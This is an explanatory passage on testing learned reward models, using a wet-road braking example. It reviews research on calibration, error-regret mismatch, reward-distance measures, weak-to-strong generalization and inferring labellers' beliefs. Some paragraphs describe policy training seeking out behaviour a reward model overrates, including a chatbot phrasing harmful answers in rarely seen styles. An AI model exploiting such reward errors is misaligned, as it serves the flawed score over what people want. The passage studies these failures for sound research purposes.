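Researchers usually test a reward model by setting aside some labels, fitting the model to the rest, and counting how often it gives the higher score to the clip the labeller chose in the set-aside labels. They call this held-out accuracy. If one crossing in ten is wet and the test labels are correct, the previous section's reward model, which always favours late braking, is 90% accurate overall but 0% accurate on wet crossings. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for each condition, though even then it is weak evidence about how a car will drive.

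### Accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar inputs

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that scores summaries of English texts. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked whether the model still preferred the better summary.

| Text | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
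|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

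In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries. With slight damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too and calibration recovered. A driving reward model with the same pattern would be more misleading on a slightly unfamiliar road than on a bizarre one. This is a guess based on a single model, and LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift.

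A reward model can also be well calibrated and still reflect labellers' false beliefs. Labellers who think the wet skid rate is 0.5% choose late braking 68% of the time. A reward model that scores late braking at +0.75 predicts that rate exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a car trained on it skids on 10% of wet approaches.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a small teacher model labels data for a larger student model, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. For each of three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones, they trained a teacher on half of the data with its original labels, had it relabel the other half, and trained a student on those new labels. They then tested the student on the same dataset and on the other two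 of its kind. The table gives the accuracy of models from the Llama family trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, standard training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, with the proposed fix | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model trained on original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

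The student model appears reasonably accurate on HelpSteer3 but does little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues conclude that gains on familiar data may not transfer to unfamiliar data, although there was some uneven transfer. With standard training, students outperformed their teachers on unfamiliar datasets in 22 of 24 combinations. Across the unfamiliar datasets, the students' accuracy averaged 6.4 percentage points below that of a large model trained on each dataset's own labels. Replacing the teacher's labels with the original ones would still leave a gap of 5.2 points, so most of the shortfall comes from the change of dataset.

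The proposed fix, ANCHOR, penalizes training that moves the student's internal representation of an answer away from that of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is meant to stop the student from replacing generally useful features with quirks of one dataset. ANCHOR reduced the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, but it did not always help. A student from the Qwen family trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

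The datasets also follow different labelling rules, so a student may score lower for applying a different standard rather than for making a mistake. Le and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards. ANCHOR still fits the labels it receives, so it offers no obvious protection against a mistaken expectation that all labellers share.

### How a small error can cause a large loss

Even when the test labels are correct, a learned reward can have a low average error and still make a rare but disastrous one. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in a summary of their ICML paper. They measure regret, the return lost by following the learned reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns.

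Suppose 10% of the training clips show wet roads and the car brakes late in 1% of those, so wet late braking makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model might score everything else correctly but give wet late braking +0.75 instead of −4. That error is as large as the reward's whole range, but averaged over the data it is only 0.1% of the range. A car trained on this reward brakes late on every wet approach. If 10% of approaches are wet, its regret is 37%. On wet roads alone, its regret is 100%, because late braking is the worst choice there.

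Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below a chosen level $L$ if the average error $\varepsilon$, as a share of the reward's range, satisfies

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $D(s,a)$ is the share of training data with action $a$ in state $s$. The limit depends on the rarest combination because a reward model can be badly wrong there with little effect on its average error. At the crossing, treated as a single decision with $\gamma = 0$, keeping regret below 10% would require an average error below about 0.0016%. The bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof could not relax it much.

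Sometimes no dataset can guarantee that a reward model with low error on it won't overrate a bad policy. Suppose the tolerated error is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that have no state-action pairs in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. A reward model can overrate that policy and stay within the tolerance. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can phrase a harmful answer in many styles, some of which hardly appear in the training data.

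These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model can have a low error, but engineers might rarely end up with one. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case. Still, policy training searches for high scores, so it is more likely than a random test to find behaviour that the model overrates.

Measuring the return instead of the error helps only if the test covers the right situations. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, simulated users who put different weights on features such as keeping speed and staying in lane. They treated randomly chosen weights as estimates of a user's weights, planned the best path for each estimate, and measured how good the user would find it. In a driving simulation, the correlation between results in training and test situations averaged 0.48 and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90.

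The rank correlation averaged 0.76, so estimates that did better in training usually did better in the test too, although Wilde and Alonso-Mora call these correlations weak. They also prove that an estimate that is nearly optimal in training can be arbitrarily bad in some other situation. Comparing the weights directly is no more reliable. In a navigation example, two estimates were equally close to the user's weights, but each beat the other on one of two tasks.

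### Measuring the distance between two rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing a learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. Its distance, EPIC, ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. This is useful because equivalent rewards can have very different numerical values, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

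The first step removes potential-based shaping. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a transition out of state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn independently at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC then replaces each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Shaping that adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward for reaching $s'$ also lowers $\gamma\, m(s')$ by $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes the constant that remains. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

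At the crossing, the first step shifts all the scores equally, so only the correlation affects the distance. The true reward is 1 for a safe late stop, −49 for a skid and 0 for an early stop. The dry-road reward model gives 0.75 for any late braking and 0 for early braking. The table gives the distance between the two rewards for samples with equal numbers of late and early attempts.

| Late-braking attempts in the sample | EPIC distance |
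|---|---|
| 10% end in a skid | 0.77 |
| 0.5% end in a skid | 0.65 |
| None end in a skid | 0 |

With no skids in the sample, both rewards simply favour late braking, and the distance gives no hint of the danger.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$16K \lVert R \rVert_2 (1-\gamma)^{-1} D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either reward's best policy as it is in the sample. The bound applies to any dynamics, including a wet road, if the sample covers what happens there. If half the sample shows late braking with a skid rate of 0.5%, skids make up 0.25% of the sample. Late braking on a wet road causes skids 10% of the time, so $K$ is 40 and the bound is very loose. If the sample has no skids, no value of $K$ works. A large distance can also be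 harmless, since a distance of 0.65 is compatible with perfect behaviour on a dry road.

Another weakness of EPIC is that its first step draws states independently, so it may score impossible transitions, such as a car jumping across a junction. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows that learned rewards can be unreliable on such transitions. In one test with a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from preferences had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one fitted directly to reward values, 0.165 against 0.182. But policies trained on the preference-based reward did worse, earning 33 against 82. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to choose plausible next states. It ranked the two rewards correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the other.

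DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after testing, but rain changes them. Engineers could give it a wet-road model, but the result would then depend on whether that model represents the road's grip correctly.

Both distances also require a true reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could fit a substitute to a large human dataset. If the people who labelled that dataset also underestimate wet-road skids, a learned reward with the same mistake will look accurate.

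### Training a new policy on the learned reward

The most direct test is to train a new policy on the learned reward in the new condition and measure its true return. Gleave and colleagues did this in a simulated maze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze, using simulated data based on the true reward, then trained new policies in that maze and in a second one with the wall in a different place.

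| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the truth | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from preferences carried over well. This is encouraging, but its labels contained no false beliefs. The last two rows use the method of Fu and colleagues. The policies trained alongside those rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of about −5, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Even the state-only version failed, although it had worked for Fu and colleagues.

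Another test used a reward designed to be correct everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was too high. New policies trained on it had returns of about −30. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when the sample came from random behaviour, but 0.40 when the sample mixed random and expert behaviour. The mixture revealed the error because the expert actions took the agent past the wall and the random actions then led it off course.

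A reward can fail this test even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used simulated labels to teach a virtual robot to run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

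More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns too little about the mistakes a new policy makes early in training. By the same reasoning, a car that already brakes well would supply few clips of bad braking, and its reward model might be poorly suited to training the next car. The trend did not appear in their simpler grid environments, and in one of those, averaging five reward networks eliminated the failures.

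Retraining can also give misleading results. A new policy may fail because the training algorithm is weak, even though the reward is good, or succeed because the test condition doesn't expose an error in the reward. For example, suppose the learned skid penalty is 20 and the true penalty is 50. The learned reward still gives the right behaviour on the dry road (0.5% skid rate) and the wet road (10%). On a damp road with a skid rate of 4%, the learned value of late braking is 1 − 0.04 × 20 = +0.2, but the true value is −1. The car would pass the dry and wet tests but brake late on the damp road. Engineers therefore need to test near the skid rate at which the right choice changes, as well as in the worst weather.

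### Test labels that share the mistake

Accuracy measures agreement with the test labels, so it is only as reliable as the labellers. Suppose one reward model scores late braking higher on the wet road and another correctly scores early braking higher. The table shows how often each model's scores would match different labellers' judgements.

| Source of the wet-road test labels | Model that favours late braking | Model that favours early braking |
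|---|---|---|
| One labeller who believes the skid rate is 0.5% | 68% | 32% |
| Majority vote of five such labellers | 81% | 19% |
| One labeller who knows it is 10% | 2% | 98% |

When labellers are mistaken, the dangerous model scores best on the test. Taking a majority vote makes this worse, because it removes the random answers that happened to be right. Reporting accuracy by condition doesn't help, because the test labels are wrong in the condition of interest.

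Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied a comparable problem without human labellers. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary pictures, had it label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the stronger model became less accurate than its supervisor. They could measure this because they had the true labels. If they had graded both models using the supervisor's labels instead, the supervisor would have scored 100%.

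Measured outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about grip. If 100 late-braking runs on a wet test track produce 10 skids, the 95% interval for the skid rate is about 5% to 18%, well above the 2% break-even point. Simulated runs are cheaper and safer, but a simulator that models grip incorrectly repeats the labellers' mistake. Someone still has to decide how bad a skid is compared with a delay.

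Instructed experts can judge things that are harder to count, such as whether a manoeuvre would frighten a cyclist. Developers can tell them the measured skid rate and how precisely the car brakes. The trial by Shaheen and colleagues suggests that such messages change feedback. An incorrect figure would bias every expert in the same direction. Experts may also have different tastes from passengers, so their disagreement with the reward model isn't necessarily an error.

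Paired clips that show identical driving on a dry and a wet road can test a reward model without a known correct answer. If the model scores late braking 0.75 higher in both versions, its scores don't account for the water. A change between the versions is harder to interpret. Labellers who think the wet skid rate is 1.5% would value late braking at +0.25, so their preference changes with the rain but is still wrong. A smaller score for late braking might also reflect a preference for gentle driving. Paired clips are therefore an easy way to find reward models whose scores don't depend on road conditions, but measured outcomes are better evidence that the scores have changed by the right amount.

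### How many wet-road comparisons are enough

Suppose engineers have reliable answers for a set of wet-road comparisons and the reward model gets all of them right. The highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With $n = 300$, $p$ is just under 1%. A single error raises the number needed for the same conclusion to about 473.

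If 10% of clips are wet, a random sample needs about 3,000 comparisons to include 300 wet ones on average, and about 3,300 for a 95% chance of at least 300. A reward model that got every dry comparison right and every wet one wrong would score about 90% on such a sample. Deliberately selecting wet clips avoids labelling about 2,700 dry ones.

The comparisons must also be independent, because 300 clips from one flooded junction provide little evidence about other junctions. The answers must be more reliable than individual labels. Even well-informed labellers choose late braking on the wet road about 1.8% of the time, so a perfect reward model would have only a 0.4% chance of agreeing with 300 of their labels in a row.

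Fluri and colleagues' results show that an error rate below 1% would not guarantee safe driving. But testing a retrained car directly can quickly reveal a large error. For example, a car that always brakes late has a 96% chance of skidding at least once in 30 wet approaches.

### From biased labels to measured harm

None of the experiments described so far starts with human labels biased in one condition and measures the resulting harm in another. Shaheen and colleagues changed people's beliefs and measured their feedback, but did not train a policy on it. Dandekar and colleagues studied people's judgements of driving, then used simulated labellers to measure the effect of false beliefs on a policy. Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a new maze, but on rewards learned from accurate simulated data. Le and colleagues changed datasets and mainly measured accuracy.

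The randomised experiment suggested earlier for the crossing could be extended to combine these steps. Researchers would tell one group of labellers that the wet skid rate is 0.5% and the other that it is 10%, then fit a separate reward model to each group's labels. They would use each reward model to train new policies in wet and icy simulators with the correct grip, and count the skids.

If every labeller believed the message and the learner treated the labels as scores for the actions themselves, the first group's car would skid about 100 times in 1,000 approaches on a wet road, and about 300 times on an icy road with a 30% skid rate. The second group's car would brake early and avoid these skids. Real labellers would probably differ less, because some would doubt the message, and the experiment would measure how much of the difference remains.

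## Inferring what labellers expected

If engineers know what a labeller thought was happening in a clip, they can treat the label as a judgement of that instead of what really happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had taken hold. A learner will reward grasping, rather than hovering in front of the ball, if it attributes this approval to the grasp people thought they saw instead of the hand's real position.

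The same correction works at the wet crossing. If a labeller values late braking at +0.75, with a bonus of 1 for the time saved, and expects a skid 0.5% of the time, their skid penalty must be 50. At the true skid rate of 10%, late braking is therefore worth −4 to them. Engineers seldom know what the labeller expected, though, so they have to estimate it along with the reward.

### Estimating beliefs and wants from ratings

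Gong and Zhang designed an algorithm called GeReL to estimate a labeller's reward function and beliefs about the dynamics from ratings of a robot's behaviour. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of features that the engineers choose in advance, such as whether the robot is wet. GeReL represents the labeller's beliefs as the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It estimates the weights and these probabilities, and takes the true dynamics as given.

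To connect these to a rating, Gong and Zhang assume that the labeller works out how the robot ought to behave, given what they want and what they believe, and marks the robot by how closely it complies. If $\pi$ is the policy the labeller has in mind, with better actions more probable, the expected rating of a demonstration with $n$ actions is

$$M \times \big[\pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times \pi(a_2 \mid s_2) \times \dots \times \pi(a_n \mid s_n)\big]^{1/n}$$

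where $M$ is the top mark. The $n$th root keeps long demonstrations from scoring lower merely because they contain more actions. With a top mark of 10, the optimistic labeller would give late braking on the wet road about 6.8, and a well-informed labeller would give it 0.2.

The formula has no term for how the demonstration ends. The optimist gives late braking 6.8 whether the car stops or skids, unless the car takes further actions. Marklund and Van Roy found this weakness in advantage-based models. A real labeller who sees a skid will surely mark the demonstration down.

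GeReL starts from a prior, which represents what the engineers consider plausible before seeing any ratings. For the reward weights, this is a bell curve. For each list of believed probabilities, it is a Dirichlet distribution, which says how plausible each possible list is (a 0.5% chance of a skid, say, or a 10% chance). The exact updated distribution is too complicated to calculate, so GeReL looks for a simpler distribution $q$ that approximates it, by maximising

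$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{weights, beliefs})\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The first term favours weights and beliefs that predict the ratings well, and the second penalises moving far from the prior. In each round, the algorithm draws random samples of weights and beliefs from $q$. For each sample, it calculates the policy that a labeller with those weights and beliefs would have in mind, and the ratings they would give. It then shifts $q$ towards the samples that best predicted the real ratings. The rounds continue until $q$ converges. The output is a central estimate of the reward weights and a distribution over the labeller's beliefs.

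Gong and Zhang make two simplifications that can hide uncertainty. They fix the width of the bell curve in advance, so the ratings cannot change the estimated uncertainty about the weights. They also treat the weights and the beliefs as independent in $q$. At the crossing, the evidence might support either a low believed risk with a high penalty or a high believed risk with a low penalty. Because of the independence assumption, $q$ cannot represent this trade-off, and will tend to concentrate on one combination and understate the uncertainty.

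GeReL was tested on a 7 by 7 grid with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. The simulated labellers had false beliefs about the controls. Some thought "up" and "down" were reversed, and others thought all four directions were rotated. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the truth.

| Method | Reward error, reversed controls | Belief error, reversed controls | Reward error, rotated controls | Belief error, rotated controls |
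|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Adapted earlier method (SERD) | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |

Assuming that labellers' beliefs were correct roughly doubled the error in the reward and made the algorithm converge in the opposite direction from the truth. This is because a labeller who wants the robot at the top of the grid but thinks the vertical controls are reversed will approve when it presses "down", and so will a labeller who wants it at the bottom and understands the controls. The two differ mainly in how strongly they prefer each button in different parts of the grid. GeReL can use these subtle differences because the simulated ratings follow its own formula, which real ratings are unlikely to follow so closely.

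Gong and Zhang also ran GeReL on the ratings of the coffee robots. It generally inferred that people expected the humanoid to spill more coffee under an umbrella, and that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. Both results agree with the answers people gave before seeing the demonstrations. When the researchers fixed people's assumed beliefs at the true dynamics, GeReL inferred that people cared more about keeping the other robot dry.

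This is the most direct evidence that estimating beliefs can recover a preference from real human feedback, but it is weak. The study was very small, and seven ratings cannot determine a person's beliefs about every state and action, so the estimates must have depended heavily on the prior. Agreement with a five-point questionnaire also checks only the direction of the estimates.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

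It is easier to separate a person's beliefs from their wants when their goal is already known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first observe people performing tasks with known rewards. They assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ comes from the known reward and the dynamics the person believes in. Only the believed dynamics are unknown, so the algorithm searches for the dynamics that make the person's actions most probable. It can then use these estimated dynamics to interpret the same person's actions when their goal is unknown.

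If someone is observed on only one task with one target, an algorithm can explain anything they do by supposing they believe every action leads to that target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour in all of them. They also try limiting the beliefs to mix-ups between real actions, so a person may expect "left" to do what "right" does but not something impossible. In a simulated grid, both restrictions improved the estimates, though the second helped only when the false beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

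The researchers compared this approach with a version of SERD that estimates rewards and beliefs at the same time. In a simulated grid, SERD did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues used. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out from each key press where the player seemed to expect the spacecraft to go, and chose the action that would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game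 carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate, since nobody can observe the player's real beliefs. But the assistant also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft may be easier to land whatever the player believes.

Engineers could apply the same idea to labellers with a game. Labellers choose between braking early and braking late on a simulated road. Braking late earns them 1 point, but they lose a stated number of points if the car skids. Because the game fixes the rewards, their choices depend on how likely they think a skid is. A labeller who finds the two options equally attractive when the penalty is 200 points must put the risk at 1 in 200, or 0.5%. One who finds them equally attractive at 10 points must put it at 10%. Engineers could then use this estimate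 to interpret the same person's ordinary labels, where the skid penalty is unknown.

### Fitting a value function instead of beliefs

The bootstrapped-return model fits the reward $R$ and the labeller's value estimates $V$ together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, without estimating the labeller's believed dynamics. Engineers then train the system on $R$ alone.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the aim with chess. A person who only wants to win will often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. Capturing the queen matters only as a step towards winning, so the learner should put the advantage of the capture into $V$ and keep $R$ for the win itself. If the person overrates queens, the mistake stays in $V$ and does no harm.

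Specifying $V$ takes far fewer numbers than fully describing someone's beliefs. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves, believed dynamics can involve 2,400 separate probabilities, but $V$ has only 25 values. However, $V$ combines everything the labeller expects into one number per state, so engineers couldn't tell from it which belief to check against the facts. A low value for a car approaching a wet junction could mean that the labeller fears the water, doubts the brakes or expects a bad driver. The method also needs clips in which the important outcomes are visible, as the unfinished braking clips showed.

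### What a labeller thinks a clip contains

Lang and Forré doubt that people carry probabilities for whole sequences of events in their heads. They instead describe a clip by its features, such as "arrives promptly" or "skids", and describe a belief by how strongly the labeller thinks each feature is present. For a clip $o$, write $\epsilon(o)$ for the list of believed features. For a complete stretch of behaviour $\xi$, write $\lambda(\xi)$ for the list of features it really has. If $w$ is the list of weights that the person gives to the features, then

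$$\text{rating of } o = \epsilon(o) \cdot w \qquad \text{true return of } \xi = \lambda(\xi) \cdot w$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Engineers who know $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ can solve for weights that explain the ratings, then use them to calculate true returns.

Several sets of weights may explain the same ratings. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the returns that can result from altering the weights while keeping every rating the same. They call the belief model complete if the only such change is zero. One way to guarantee completeness is to show labellers clips varied enough that the true features of any behaviour are a weighted combination of the features the labellers believed those clips had.

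In a small example with two features, prompt arrival and skidding, the optimistic labeller rates a clip of late braking on the wet road that stops before the outcome. They expect the car to arrive promptly, with a 0.5% chance of a skid, and give the clip +0.75. This rating is consistent with weights of 1 for prompt arrival and −50 for a skid, but also with weights of 0.75 and 0. At the true skid rate of 10%, late braking would be worth −4 under the first pair and +0.75 under the second, so the rating isn't enough to determine how the car should brake.

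Now the labeller also rates a clip in which the car brakes late and visibly skids, and gives it −49. Only the weights 1 and −50 fit both ratings. From these, the engineers can calculate that late braking on the wet road is worth −4 to this labeller, even though the labeller still believes that wet roads are safe and still approves of the unfinished clip. They can also calculate this without the weights, because late braking on the real wet road has the same features as a mix of about 90.5% of the unfinished clip and 9.5% of the skidding one, and combining the two ratings in those proportions also gives −4.

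In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator of computer code overlooks a security flaw in one program and sees no flaws in the others, so the ratings are consistent with a reward that favours flaws. Adding a program in which the evaluator spots the flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the first one. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace additional cases. In another example, a robot hand presses a button in a square that the evaluator sees only from below. If engineers know that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, the ambiguity disappears.

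All of this depends on describing the labeller's beliefs correctly. Suppose the engineers wrongly assume that the optimist expects a 10% skid rate. Weights of about 6.3 for arriving promptly and −55.3 for a skid then fit both ratings perfectly, and the calculated value of late braking on the wet road is +0.75. The car brakes late, and the engineers cannot see their mistake in the data. They could find it by adding a clip of late braking that ends in a safe stop, which the labeller rates at 1. The two clips with visible outcomes give weights of 1 and −50, and with those weights, the +0.75 rating for the unfinished clip implies that the labeller expects a skid rate of 0.5%. Clips that show the outcome can therefore help to measure what labellers expect when the outcome is missing.

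The arithmetic is simpler than it would be for real labelling because it assumes numerical ratings with no noise. Lang and Forré make the same assumption in their main results.

Engineers cannot list all the features that a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also study substitute models. A substitute covers the true belief model if it can reproduce both the ratings and the true returns for any weights the person might have. If it is also complete, it gives the correct returns even though the engineers never learn the person's real features or beliefs. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

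They propose building the substitute from a large AI model, whose internal activity seems to represent many human concepts in a fairly simple, linear way. One copy would process the complete behaviour, while a second would process only what the labeller saw and would need to share the labeller's blind spots. Engineers might instruct the second copy to think like a typical human evaluator, train it to do so, or use a less capable version from earlier in the model's training. They would fit a linear reward that predicts the labels from the second copy's activity, then apply that reward to the first copy's activity.

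Lang and Forré call matching human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave testing the method to future experiments. For driving, an earlier version of a model might well misjudge wet roads, but it would have to misjudge them in the same way as the labellers do.

### When no reward fits both worlds

Even perfect knowledge of a person's beliefs may not lead to a reward that the person would accept. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies people who write a reward function themselves. Each person expects certain behaviour, such as reaching one state and avoiding another, and chooses a reward that would produce it in the world as they picture it.

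In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. Any reward that makes the agent press the correct switch would lead to the unsafe state in the world the person imagines, so they would reject it. The rewards they would accept make the real agent press the wrong switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that meets a person's expectations in both the real and imagined worlds.

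The example seems to depend on attaching rewards to actions taken in states. The agent cannot act in an end state, so all the reward has to go on the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both worlds. The result is therefore a strong reason for caution about scores for actions, like the +0.75 for late braking, but it is less of a problem for rewards on outcomes. At the crossing, the optimist and a well-informed engineer could both accept a reward of 1 for the time saved and −50 for a skid, though they would disagree about how the car should then drive.

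Mechergui and Sreedharan's method recovers the expectations behind a reward instead of correcting the reward. It requires a model of how the person pictures the world, which they suggest obtaining with methods like those of Gong and Zhang or Reddy and colleagues. The algorithm computes which behaviours would be best under the written reward in the person's imagined world. A state that none of these behaviours visit may be one the person wants to avoid, and a state that all of them visit may be a goal. The algorithm then searches for behaviour in the real world that avoids every state of the first kind and visits every state of the second. If it finds none, it queries the person about the states that cause the conflict and searches again.

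The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid, with simulated people who answered every question correctly. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25 and was highest on a grid of 121 squares. The resulting behaviour always met the person's expectations. A simplified version of an existing method, which turned the same two groups of states directly into rewards and penalties, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

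Asking questions can reveal an outcome that a person left out because they thought it was impossible. Somebody who has never seen a car slide on a film of water might not think to penalise it until an algorithm generates a question about whether the car may enter the junction sideways. But the guarantee assumes that engineers know exactly what the person believes about the world, and that the person understands the question.

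### Can behaviour separate wants from beliefs?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that we cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour alone if we know nothing about how they make decisions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give a short version of the proof in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A decision procedure is a rule that turns a reward and a situation into behaviour. For any reward, there is a procedure that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour we observed. That pair fits the data as well as the true reward and procedure do, however much data there is.

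Opposite preferences can produce the same behaviour. A driver who brakes late might like arriving promptly and choose well, or might hate arriving promptly and always choose the worst option by their own standards. The two would drive identically, but a car built to serve the second driver's supposed wishes would do the opposite of what the first driver wants.

Gong and Zhang reply that the proof covers only cases in which the decision procedure is unknown. GeReL fixes the procedure by assuming that people rate behaviour against the best policy they can imagine, so it infers only the reward and the believed dynamics. This assumption rules out explaining a rating with a procedure that ignores the reward. But Gong and Zhang concede that different combinations of reward and belief may still explain the same ratings, and that estimating beliefs as well as rewards makes this problem worse.

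The reply is correct about the proof, but it does not show that engineers can separate wants from beliefs. Even with a fixed procedure, the optimistic labeller at the crossing makes the same choices as someone who knows the true risk but hardly minds a skid, because only the believed risk multiplied by the penalty affects the choice. Telling them apart requires something other than more labels of the same kind, such as a clip that shows the outcome, a task with known rewards, a direct question or a prior. If people don't follow the assumed procedure, the algorithm will wrongly attribute the difference to their beliefs or wants.

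Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a procedure by training a neural network to imitate how people plan. Since the proof rules out doing this with no assumptions, they tried two versions with different assumptions. In one, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people plan fairly well, so they first trained it to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour.

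The simulations covered 12 kinds of people on 14-by-14 grids. Some didn't plan far enough ahead, and others gave in to nearby temptations. The overconfident ones are most like an optimistic labeller, because they overestimated how likely each action was to have its most likely result, and so walked too close to danger. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an agent earned when it used the inferred reward.

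| Simulated people | Assume optimal | Assume noisy but unbiased | Learn, with some rewards known | Learn, starting near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming it. For overconfident people the gain was small, because one of the two fixed assumptions always did about as well. But the engineers would have to know which assumption to choose, whereas the learning version that started near optimal did well in both rows. Without that starting point, the average fell to 2.6%.

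The neural network was also a poor planner. For simulated people who planned optimally, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network with access to known rewards recovered 86.9%. For overconfident people without noise, the exact method reached 97.5% even though it ignored their bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need to combine learning from data with known facts about human biases. They tested only simulated people, so we don't yet know how well this would work with real ones.

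### From dry-road beliefs to wet-road beliefs

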